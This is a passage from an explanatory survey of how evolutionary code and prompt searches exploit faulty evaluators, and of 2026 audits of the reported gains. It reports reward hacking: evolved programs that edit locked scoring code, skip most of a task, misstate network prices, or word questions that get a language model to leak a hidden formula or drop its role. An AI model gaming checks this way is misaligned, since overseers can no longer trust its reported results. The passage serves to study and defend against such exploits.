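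Terence Tao, a member of the team, explains the remedy in a blog post, *math discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025). The evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. One way to do this is to limit how far any point travels between two listed positions. If a point travels at most d, it is always within d/2 of at least one of those positions, so it stays inside if both are at least d/2 from the nearest wall.

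With the stricter evaluator, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 percent of the area of Gerver's sofa, which a mathematician had recently proved to be the largest possible. It also found a new solid shape for a three-dimensional corridor with two turns. The team estimates the shape's volume at 1.84 but can prove only that it is at least 1.81, which still exceeds the estimated 1.77 of the better of two earlier designs. Standard geometry software did not help here because its errors built up over thousands of cuts and often made the calculation fail.

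### Tolerances and the packing of 26 circles

Programmers add tolerances, which allow small errors, so that rounding doesn't make a checker reject valid solutions. For example, two circles with radii 0.1 and 0.2 just touch if their centres are 0.3 apart. But in ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out very slightly larger than 0.3, so a strict test would reject the circles as overlapping.

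AlphaEvolve exploited a numerical tolerance in its evaluator while working on a question from Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. In a counterexample, every vertex would have four others at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. According to Tao, AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the points in almost the same position, so the evaluator counted their distances as equal.

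The team then scaled each polygon to a fixed size and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. As a cluster of points shrinks to a width s, the differences between their distances from a far vertex shrink in proportion to s, or to s² if the points lie side by side as seen from that vertex. Dividing by s² removes the benefit of clustering in either case. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none in which every vertex has four.

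In other problems, a tolerance can slightly inflate a real result. One popular test is to pack 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If the evaluator allows circles to overlap by up to e and to cross the edge of the square by up to e/2, every radius in a valid packing can grow by e/2, which adds 26 × e/2 = 13e to the score.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* lists 2.6340 as the best human result, 2.6358 for AlphaEvolve and 2.63599 for its own system, Vesper. The table compares the possible gain from the tolerance with the margins between these rounded figures.

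| Accepted overlap e | Possible gain, 13e | Share of AlphaEvolve's margin over the human result (0.0018) | Share of Vesper's margin over AlphaEvolve (0.00019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 72% | 684% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00013 | 7% | 68% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000013 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 0.000000001 | 0.000000013 | 0.0007% | 0.007% |

A tolerance of a millionth could not explain either record, but it could reverse the order of two results that differ only in the fifth decimal place, such as 2.63598 and 2.63599, which are among Vesper's best scores under different settings. A tolerance can also affect comparisons between later improvements to AlphaEvolve's packing. Georgiev and colleagues note that these have changed only the later decimals, and that further gains depend mostly on computing time.

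The correction is to shrink every radius by e/2. If the distance between two centres is at least r₁ + r₂ − e, it is also at least (r₁ − e/2) + (r₂ − e/2), so the smaller circles do not overlap, and they still fit inside the square. This lowers the score by exactly 13e, so no accepted packing can beat the best valid one by more than 13e. With e = 0.000001, a score of 2.63599 becomes 2.635977, which still beats 2.6358. If the evaluator also allows an error of e at the edges, each radius must shrink by e, which lowers the score by 26e.

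### A language model inside the evaluator

In a more playful experiment, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that guessed hidden mathematical functions. A correct guess earned 1,000 points. A program lost 1 point each time it requested the function's value at a chosen position, and 10 points each time it asked a simple question of a language model that knew the function. The researchers had told this model never to reveal the function completely.

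Each program was tested on about a hundred functions and asked a model several questions about each, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model. The programs evolved questions that sometimes led the model to include the formula in its answer, and selection then favoured programs that obtained the formula quickly. The researchers changed the evaluator to accept only "yes" or "no" and to treat any other answer as "yes". This stopped the model from revealing the formula, but it still gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions. The programs did better than ones that could not ask questions but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

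The evaluator for a logic puzzle had the opposite fault and gave a correct solution too low a score. Cheap language models played three guards, some of whom had to lie, and a program had to question them to find a prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always identify the right door if the guards followed the rules. These questions earned only $83 on average over the 36 arrangements of guards and doors, because the models misunderstood complicated questions. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. The search reached the full $110 only with questions that bypassed the puzzle by instructing the guards to drop their roles and tell the truth.

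In both experiments the rules of the task existed only as instructions to a language model, which did not always follow them. Ordinary code could have enforced the puzzle's rules if the programs had written their questions in a fixed logical notation, but the researchers wanted to study conversation in plain English.

### Exact arithmetic, intervals and formal proof

Exact arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance. Measured in tenths, the two touching circles have radii of 1 and 2 and centres 3 apart, and 1 + 2 is exactly 3. A program can check any packing whose coordinates and radii have finitely many decimals in this way. It multiplies everything by a power of ten to get whole numbers, then tests whether

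(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²,

which avoids square roots.

For the kissing problem, the team first searched with ordinary rounded numbers until the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, then used a mathematical argument to turn the result into an exact one. One argument that can do this is short. Suppose that the distance between any two points in a set is at least as great as the distance of the farthest point from the origin. For two points x and y, this means

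|x|² + |y|² − 2x·y ≥ the larger of |x|² and |y|².

So 2x·y is at most the smaller of the two squares, which is at most |x||y|. The cosine of the angle between x and y is therefore at most 1/2, and the angle is at least 60 degrees. Spheres of radius 1 centred in those directions at distance 2 from the origin do not overlap. A program can round the points' coordinates to integers on a fine grid and test the condition exactly.

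This check can reject a correct answer. In the plane, for example, six circles fit round a central one only at angles of exactly 60 degrees, and no points with whole-number coordinates form those angles. The check works for arrangements with some slack, or with directions that whole-number coordinates can represent exactly. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a similar restriction when they searched for points and lines that meet as often as possible. They used only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which excludes some arrangements.

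Interval arithmetic is more flexible. The program stores each number as a lower and an upper limit, and rounds outwards at every step so that the true value stays between them. If the distance between two centres lies somewhere from 0.29999999 to 0.30000001 and the radii add up to 0.3, the circles may or may not overlap, so the program must reject them. If each radius shrinks by 0.000001, the sum is 0.299998, which is below the lower limit, and the circles pass. Tao recommends using exact or interval arithmetic and assuming the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain, but warns that designing such a checker takes considerable human effort.

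None of these methods can test a claim about infinitely many cases. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a grid of p × p × p points where arithmetic wraps round at a prime number p. The evaluator tested each program on many large primes. One construction appeared to work for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, with a size of

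p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, another Google system, derived such formulas with proofs, and the researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, they then used another system, AlphaProof, to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The translation worked only because the proof was fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained the mathematics it needed. In four dimensions, AlphaProof could not handle the proof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the counts, so the researchers checked the argument by hand. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) likewise says that mathematics found by AI needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify it. A formal proof protects against errors in reasoning and arithmetic,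 but someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one the mathematicians meant to prove.

### Evaluators that trust the candidate

As the opening section explained, some of the programs that evolved to manage a language model's cache scored well by keeping all of it, because the evaluator relied on them to follow the rules and did not check how many entries they returned. At the compression level used in the main search, a program should keep about 696 entries for a text of 4,096 tokens.

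*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes the stricter rule that followed. A policy that selects entries one by one must return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats and no positions outside the text. The evaluator marks any other output invalid instead of scoring it. Policies that select blocks of 20 entries need a looser rule, because an exact test would reject a policy that kept 34 whole blocks, or 680 entries, as these policies could. A limit of one block above the permitted number would suit both kinds.

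The search also changed code that the researchers had meant to lock. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source program similar to AlphaEvolve, and put markers around the part of the file that the language model was supposed to edit. The step that selects entries was outside the markers. But OpenEvolve's standard instructions to the model did not mention the markers, and the code that applied the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file.

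In a run of 1,500 rounds, a legitimate program at round 1,073 scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 scored by the researchers' best policy. At round 1,264, a program that had rewritten the locked selection step took the lead with 95.6, the score for a full cache. The researchers discarded this result and reported the earlier program. They propose rejecting edits outside the markers, telling the language model about the rule, and checking the output for policies that keep everything. The output check is the most important because it still works if a program bypasses the lock in another way.

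A program can inflate its score without editing the evaluator if the evaluator relies on the program's own code. AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) includes one mathematician's account of a program that created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. If an evaluator uses the list's length to count the points in a set, such a list can contain one point but return a length of a million. The evaluator can avoid this by copying the points into an ordinary list and counting those.

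A different problem arose in Google DeepMind's work on probes, because the researchers changed what they wanted to measure. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, AlphaEvolve started from an existing design and searched for probes with a lower weighted total of false alarms and missed attacks. The researchers ran this search early in the project and later judged all their probes with somewhat different weights.

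Such a change can reverse a ranking. Suppose probe A raises false alarms on 1 percent of harmless requests and misses 20 percent of attacks, while probe B has rates of 3 and 10 percent. If both errors count equally, B is better, with a total of 13 against A's 21. If false alarms count ten times as much, A is better, with 30 against B's 40, but a search that used equal weights may already have discarded A. The first objective was misspecified by the later standard, though it may have been exactly what its designers intended at the time.

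The evolved probe still beat the other baseline designs on the final measure, with a probability above 95 percent, estimated by repeatedly resampling the data. The tests shared no prompts with the training or validation data, and they included long texts and known methods of evading safeguards, which those data lacked. This is good evidence that the gain did not depend on the original weights or prompts, although the search might have found a better probe if it had used the final weights.

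### Reviewing the evaluator before a run

A long AlphaEvolve run can take days and thousands of calls to a language model, so finding a fault before it starts saves a lot of computing. Bäuerle and colleagues added a critique agent, a language model that reads the problem description, starting program and evaluator and looks for weaknesses that earlier searches exploited. Users also run the evaluator on a small test and look at pictures of the result before starting the full search.

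Eleven mathematicians used the system for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers report that the critique identified common exploits before the search began and that users found it helpful, but exploits remained common during the runs. One participant said that when a search seemed to be doing well, often "it was cheating". Participants typically began with short runs, looked for exploits, corrected the evaluator and started again.

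The study is weak evidence for the critique itself, because it had no comparison group without the critique and did not count the faults the critique caught or missed. The researchers also say the evidence that their tools work is limited. The critique agent works from a list of known patterns, so it is most likely to help with faults such as a missing length check. It is less likely to catch a new exploit, which may depend on an interaction between the evaluator and a program that does not exist yet.

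### A second agent that inspects candidates

In Vesper, a second agent checks each program after scoring, when there is a program to inspect, and bars suspected exploits from breeding. Its developers tested it on the 26-circle problem with two language models, with and without this inspection, and with and without a database of earlier attempts for the agents to consult. The table gives the best score from two runs in each condition.

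| Model writing the programs | Database of earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with inspection | Best score without inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without inspection, the larger model produced programs with scores above ten billion. The developers removed every score above 3 before reporting the results in the last column. Such scores are impossible because the circles cannot cover more than the area of the square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. Each radius would then be √(1/(26π)), or about 0.1106, which limits the sum to about 2.877.

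The inspection therefore kept absurd programs out of the population but did not lead to a better packing in any of the four comparisons. The developers write that it helped the larger model, but in their table that model's best score with inspection is equal in one case and lower in the other. For the smaller model, which produced no flagged programs, they suggest that inspection left less of a fixed budget for the search. Two runs per condition are too few to measure a small effect.

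The searches without inspection may have recovered because Vesper takes 30 percent of parents from the lower-scoring four fifths of the population, so valid programs could still reproduce after an exploit had taken the top places. A system that bred only from the best program would have excluded those valid programs.

The developers also conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. This is a reasonable warning, but two models and one task are too few to establish a trend. The percentages also don't show how often the inspecting agent, which used the smaller model throughout, was wrong. It might flag an unusual but valid method, or miss an exploit that looks like ordinary optimisation. For example, a program that enlarges every circle until it reaches the evaluator's tolerance may look legitimate to a reader, but an exact check would reject the packing.

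### Evaluators that change during the search

Another defence is to change the tests during the search, so that candidates cannot adapt to a fixed set. The system can draw new test cases in each generation, or add a case whenever someone finds an exploit. It can also evolve the tests alongside the candidates and reward tests that make high-scoring candidates fail. Feldt's WiseR also evolved tests, but used them to examine a fixed program.

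In the function-guessing game, the researchers used about a hundred functions so that a program could not score well by luck or by specialising in one type, and they changed the exact coefficients between runs so that programs could not memorise them. Neither measure stopped the leak, because getting the formula out of the language model worked for any function.

When tests are evolved, something must also decide whether a failure is caused by the candidate or the test. This is easy for a sorting program, because a simple checker can compare the output with the input. For the cache policies, rewarding tests that cause failures might produce tests on which no policy could do well. A person or a trusted reference program then has to exclude unfair tests, and evolution can exploit any error in the reference program.

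The cache-policy work and the mathematicians' experiments support a slower version of the idea, in which people repair the evaluator between runs. Neither study compared a changing evaluator with a fixed one on the same task, so they do not show how much an automatic version would add. Changing the evaluator during a search also requires rescoring the existing population. Otherwise a program that scored 95.6 by keeping the whole cache will stay ahead of valid programs that score 91 under the corrected evaluator.

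## The 2026 audits of reported gains

Researchers who suspect an evaluator after a search has ended can still check the result if they kept the programs. They can rerun the recorded winners or score them with corrected code, as a 2015 re-analysis did for GenProg's patches. In autumn 2026 two groups published audits of this kind, one of searches that evolve programs and the other of searches that evolve the instructions and code around a language model. In both, the largest gains came mostly from faults in the scoring, while some smaller gains survived.

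### Re-running the winners of 600 searches

In October 2026, Oved and colleagues re-examined the logs of 600 runs, 40 for each combination of three search methods and five tasks. The methods were OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs. Three tasks came from computer systems: scheduling database transactions, sending data across a network cheaply (Cloudcast), and serving requests to language models (PRISM). The other two were geometric: packing circles in a square, and placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem).

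For comparison, the same language model independently wrote 8,000 programs for each task from the description alone. The ratio of the best evolved score to the best score of these programs measures how much evolution added. For AdaEvolve on transaction scheduling, the ratio was 5.06, far above any other. AdaEvolve's best-scoring program was the exploit described in the opening section, which placed only one transaction from each of three workloads, or 3 of 300 transactions in total.

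The logs contained each program and its score but not how many transactions it had scheduled, so Oved and colleagues had to re-run programs to count them. They went through each search in order and re-ran a program only if its recorded score beat the best valid score so far, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. They applied the same check to the sampled programs, credited each search with its best complete schedule, and dropped three searches whose top programs were all exploits. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners had scheduled every transaction.

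| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Winning programs affected | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Incomplete schedules, at worst 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that sent no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1 percent |
| Cloudcast | Plans with false prices | 2 of 113 | EvoX's ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
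| PRISM | Programs that served 2 percent of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because a filter had removed them |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

Three of the five evaluators therefore accepted programs that skipped most of the task. Of the 593 winners that Oved and colleagues could check, 29 (about 5 percent) had one of these faults, and 22 of those came from PRISM. PRISM's logs recorded the share of requests served, so the researchers could exclude its exploits without running anything. The two geometry evaluators check the points and circles they receive, and they accepted no exploits.

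### Why a second run missed the false prices

Re-running a program helps only if the researchers then test something the original evaluator ignored. The short schedule still ranked first when Oved and colleagues rescored it with the official code for their September paper. They caught the error in October because the second run gave them the schedule itself, so they could compare its number of entries with the known total.

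The same method failed on Cloudcast, where a program returns a plan for sending the data along with a description of the network's links, including their prices. The simulator calculated the cost from the prices in that description instead of those in the network it had given the program. If a link costs 9 cents per gigabyte and the program lists it at 1 cent, the simulator calculates a cost of $3 for sending 300 gigabytes instead of the true $27. All the data arrive, so the plan passes a coverage check, and a second run returns the same false price and cost.

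Oved and colleagues could catch these programs only by comparing the submitted network with the original. Two of the 113 winners they could re-run misstated prices, and one of those two held EvoX's top score on the task. The simulator could have prevented the exploit by looking up the prices itself.

### Separating exploits from unequal budgets

The original comparison was also unfair to independent sampling for a reason unrelated to exploits. Researchers usually give both methods the same number of programs, but an evolved program takes more tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Its prompt contains the program to be changed and part of the archive of earlier ones, and both grow during the run. Oved and colleagues found that OpenEvolve used 23,000 tokens per program on average, EvoX 27,000 and AdaEvolve 33,900, while sampling used between 4,100 and 6,000. With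 the same number of tokens, sampling can make about six attempts for each one that evolution makes.

This correction had a much smaller effect than removing the exploits. With the exploits removed, evolution's average lead over the 15 combinations of method and task was 9 percent at equal numbers of programs and 7 percent at equal tokens. With the exploits left in, the equal-token lead would have been about 35 percent, almost entirely because of AdaEvolve's short schedule. Changing the budget would not have exposed the program behind that schedule, because AdaEvolve found it early and with few tokens, so its ratio was 5.06 on either basis.

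The audited figures support a weaker claim than Oved and colleagues' statement that evolution's margin is "often an accounting artifact". At equal numbers of programs, 11 of the 15 combinations were already within 5 percent of sampling, compared with 12 at equal numbers of tokens. Switching to equal tokens made the most difference on Heilbronn, where AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 32 to 23 percent. Evolution still helped on that task, with all three methods keeping an advantage of 23 to 28 percent.

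The comparison probably understates what evolution can do, because the evolved scores were still rising when the sampling budget ran out and the comparison stopped. The result also depends on the language model. With Google's gemini-2.5-flash on the three systems tasks, evolution was ahead by 30 percent on average at equal tokens, and by 53 to 59 percent on Cloudcast. The audit of those runs found no incomplete schedules among 118 winners, but three Cloudcast winners had misstated prices.

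Some of evolution's real gain may be achievable with less computation. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks, had a language model pick out the adjustable numbers, and tuned these with a standard optimiser for 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the final result of the 100-step run. In one Heilbronn run, evolution ended at 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

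Pelleriti and colleagues also re-scored 30 results from ALE-Bench on the private tests that decide the real contests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems they attempted. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another system's program lost 1,610, although its public score had gone up. A coverage check would not reveal this kind of failure to generalise.

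### The one-rule test and the repaired evaluation

Many recent searches leave the language model unchanged and instead evolve its prompt, a "skill" (a document of instructions for one kind of task), a store of memories, or the code that runs the model as an agent. They score each version by the model's results on a set of tasks. Developers have reported very large gains from these methods. SkillOpt-Lite, which evolves skills, reportedly raised scores on a spreadsheet benchmark by 36 to 45 percentage points.

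Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks in November 2026. They used prompts released with GEPA (a method that evolves prompts), skills released with SkillOpt-Lite, and others they evolved themselves. They tested these on the models GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Their one-rule test measures how much of a gain a single instruction can reproduce. A language model first flagged instructions in the evolved texts that might explain the gain. The researchers checked these by hand, chose the one that seemed most responsible, and wrote it as a short rule. They added this rule to the original prompt and measured the score. They did not revise any rule after seeing its result.

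Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the rule recovered a median of 90 percent of the gain. In seven combinations it recovered about half the gain or less, and in several others it did better than the full evolved text.

A gain can be real even if a short rule reproduces it. PUPA tests whether a model keeps personal details out of requests to an outside service. The rule told the model to replace such details with general descriptions, which is the task itself, and Zeng and colleagues found no fault in the scoring. The one-rule test shows that a gain was simple to obtain, but checking whether the gain was real requires a second test.

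For that second test, Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluation and rescored the same evolved texts. In some cases, the version of the benchmark released with a method had changed the official scoring, and they restored it. In others, they replaced exact text matching with grading by meaning. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference answer exactly or if two language models, shown the question and the reference answer, both accepted it.

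The median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8 across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, which covered the eight benchmarks where Zeng and colleagues found something to repair. These medians exclude PUPA and three other benchmarks with no known fault, where the gains ranged from about 3 to 18 points.

A missing instruction produced a large apparent gain on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents. The official version includes an instruction to answer with a bare value, but the version released with SkillOpt-Lite omitted it. On that version, evolution raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 35.5 to 56.6 percent, while adding a rule to answer with a bare value raised it from 35.5 to 56.9. With the official instruction restored, the unevolved prompt scored 61.0 and the evolved one 60.9, which suggests that evolution had only made up for the missing instruction.

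### Answer format on AIME 2025

AIME 2025 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and each answer is a whole number. The grading program accepted only a bare integer. If the answer was 70 and a model wrote `\boxed{70}`, the usual LaTeX for a boxed result, the program marked it wrong. The corrected program removed such wrappers before comparing the numbers.

| Model | Original scoring: unevolved | Original scoring: evolved | Original scoring: unevolved plus one rule | Repaired scoring: unevolved | Repaired scoring: evolved |
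|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 32.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.5 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 96.5 |

GPT-5.4 nano could solve about 86 percent of the problems from the start, but the original scoring counted only 32 percent as correct. The evolved prompt appeared to add 55.3 points, but under the repaired scoring it added 1.8, which is within the uncertainty of a 30-problem test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already wrote its answers in the accepted form, so it had nothing to gain. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the single rule did better than the evolved prompt because it left fewer unreadable answers.

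A format instruction can still be useful if another program has to read the answer, but it is wrong to present the higher score as better mathematics. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, describe a similar case on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. An 18-word instruction to return the shortest answer raised one model's score by 66.2 points. Without the instruction, 96.1 percent of the model's responses contained a correct answer, usually inside a longer sentence. When the surrounding program enforced short answers and reported errors back to the model, the same instruction added only 2.2 points.

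### The option that was always correct

LiveMathematicianBench turns theorems from recent research papers into questions with five options, where the task is to choose the strongest true statement. In 85 of the 177 released questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. That option is the right answer in all 85.

The test set has 106 questions, 46 of which include the option. Choosing it whenever it appears and guessing at random otherwise would give 46 + 60/5 = 58 correct answers, or 55 percent. The three models started at 29 to 39 percent. The table separates questions with the option from those without it. The starting scores on questions with the option follow from the published totals.

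| Model | With the option: unevolved | With the option: evolved | Without the option: unevolved | Without the option: evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | about 2 | 67 | 49.6 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 6 | 92 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 18 | 86 | 54.6 | 54.6 |

Each model's overall score rose by 27 to 37 points, and the whole gain came from questions with the option. Held-out questions from the same benchmark would not have revealed this, because they would share the pattern. The answer key was right in every case, so this is a misspecified objective. The AIME scoring, by contrast, had an evaluation bug that made it reject correct answers.

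The one-rule test worked poorly here because the models often ignored the rule. A single sentence telling them to choose the stronger-result option recovered between none and half of the gain. GPT-5.6 Luna chose that option on 27 percent of the relevant questions with the rule and on 92 percent with the evolved skill. The search had found both the pattern and a wording that got the models to use it. The skill claimed that the concrete options were usually understated, made the stronger-result option the default, listed the ways it might be worded, and repeated the instruction just before the final answer.

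Jin and colleagues found the same shortcut with a different skill-evolving method and a different model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model's accuracy rose from 11.2 to 71.5 percent on 53 questions with the option and fell from 52.7 to 43.7 percent on 71 without it. Its overall score therefore rose from about 35 to 56 percent, even though it became worse at the questions that required mathematics.

To repair the benchmark for a new search, Zeng and colleagues added the option as a wrong answer to other questions, so that it was correct in only half the questions where it appeared. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only about 34 percent of the questions containing it correctly by other means, so choosing the option still raised its score. New searches again gained a few points, all from questions that contained the option. Zeng and colleagues therefore judged ability only on questions without it.

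### Gains that survived

The clearest real gains came from better retrieval. HotpotQA is a benchmark of questions whose answers depend on several Wikipedia articles. Its original scoring rejected correct answers with different wording. With that scoring, the evolved prompts gained 7 to 23 points, and with grading by meaning they still gained 5.5 to 7.6. When Zeng and colleagues reran GEPA with the repaired scoring, the resulting prompts raised the share of needed articles retrieved by about 10 percentage points.

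On HoVer, which tests whether a system can find the articles needed to check a claim, the audit found no fault in the scoring, and the evolved prompts raised scores by 8 to 13 points. A one-sentence rule telling the model to name the entities whose pages were still missing recovered 91 percent of the gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only 41 to 43 percent for the other two models. The evolved prompts for those two contained other useful advice.

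The SpreadsheetBench result is less clear. The scoring code released with SkillOpt-Lite read spreadsheet cells without recalculating their formulas, so any cell with a formula counted as empty. Evolved skills instructed the model to write calculated values instead of formulas, and scores rose by 29 to 38 points. After the researchers recalculated each spreadsheet with LibreOffice, about 6 points of the gain remained. But LibreOffice cannot evaluate some of the functions the models used, so the repaired evaluation still favors skills that avoid formulas, though by less than before.

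Some larger gains from evolving the agent's code were real. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, two methods raised the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna by 16 to 32 points. The original agent remembered only its last two steps. In one run, the search changed only this setting, and the score rose by 29 points.

### Limits of the second audit

Zeng and colleagues wrote each rule after reading the evolved texts. The test shows that one sentence was enough for a gain, but not that the rest of the text had no value or that anyone would have thought of the sentence without the search. They also chose the largest reported gains, which are the most likely to involve a fault, so the fall from 17.6 to 0.8 points does not show how much published gains in general would fall.

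The audit's models differed from those the developers had used. GEPA's released prompts had evolved for GPT-4.1-mini, and they gained less on the audit's models than in the original paper. Comparing scores before and after repair on the same model avoids part of this problem, but a prompt might contain improvements that help only the model it evolved for. Two of the three tested models also graded answers by meaning. Both had to accept an answer, which reduces the risk of lenient marking but does not remove it.

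The developers of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite have had only weeks to respond. The audit contains some evidence in GEPA's favour. GEPA's improvement in retrieval on HotpotQA appeared for all three models and returned when the search was restarted with repaired scoring.

### Noise in rankings and in selection

Faulty scoring explains the very large gains, but most published differences between methods are small. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 percentage points. None of the results had an uncertainty estimate, and only six were averages over more than one run of the search.

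A reported score varies for two reasons. The same prompt scores differently each time a model uses it, with variance σ². Separate runs of a search also produce prompts of different quality, with variance τ². One run evaluated once has a variance of σ² + τ². To detect a true difference Δ between two methods with 80 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each method needs about

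N = 2 × (2.8/Δ)² × (σ² + τ²)

runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the typical standard deviation of a single result is 4.1 points. For a difference of 3.4 points this gives 2 × (2.8/3.4)² × 4.1², or 23 runs. For a difference of 1.2 points, the lower quartile of the published margins, it takes 181.

Zeng and colleagues estimated the two variances from 1,030 runs of seven methods. The last column of the table shows how often the truly best of four methods would have ranked first if each had been run once. Guessing would identify it 25 percent of the time.

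| Benchmark | Runs needed, one evaluation each | Runs needed, many evaluations each | Single runs that pick the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

Evaluating the same prompt repeatedly averages out the variation in its scores (σ²) but not the variation in quality between prompts from different runs (τ²). It helps most on Terminal-Bench, where a single prompt's scores vary a great deal and different runs produce prompts of similar quality.

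Rankings of program-evolving searches can also change with the number of runs. In their September paper, Oved and colleagues compared the three methods after one run and after 40. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve led after one run and EvoX led after 40. On Cloudcast, EvoX moved from last place to first, although the October audit suggests that a program with false prices may have contributed to that change.

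Noise also affects which candidates a search keeps. Zeng and colleagues produced 100 skills from earlier attempts at Terminal-Bench and similar tasks, measured each one repeatedly, and then tested whether a single trial could identify the better of two. It did so 49.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. Good candidates did exist, since in a separate set of 100 the best skill solved 57.5 percent of new tasks, against an average of 49.2 percent. When the researchers re-evaluated every version from 16 complete searches, the recorded gains of 7 to 9 points became changes of between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

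Language models that read the attempts and judged the skills did no better than the single trial. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), judges that read finished skills fared better, agreeing with the test scores on 108 of 126 pairs. The same study found that a judge could not reliably predict the effect of a single edit, so the two results may differ because finished skills are further apart in quality. It also found that 10 of 36 skills evolved by existing methods did worse on new tasks than using no skill.

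The finding about selection comes from one benchmark, and Zeng and colleagues do not extend it to searches for programs with deterministic scores, where repeating an evaluation is easy and gives the same result. When scores are noisy, selection favours exploits over modest improvements. If each score has a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate that is truly 2 points better wins a single comparison about 64 percent of the time, while one that gains 30 points from a scoring fault almost always wins.

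SpreadsheetBench provides a rough test of this. Under the faulty scoring, writing numbers instead of formulas raised the score by about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano found this strategy. Under the repaired scoring, it raised the score by only about 6 points, or two or three of the 39 tasks used for selection. Of the 12 skills and prompts evolved with other models under the repaired scoring, only 2 led the model to write numbers instead of formulas consistently.
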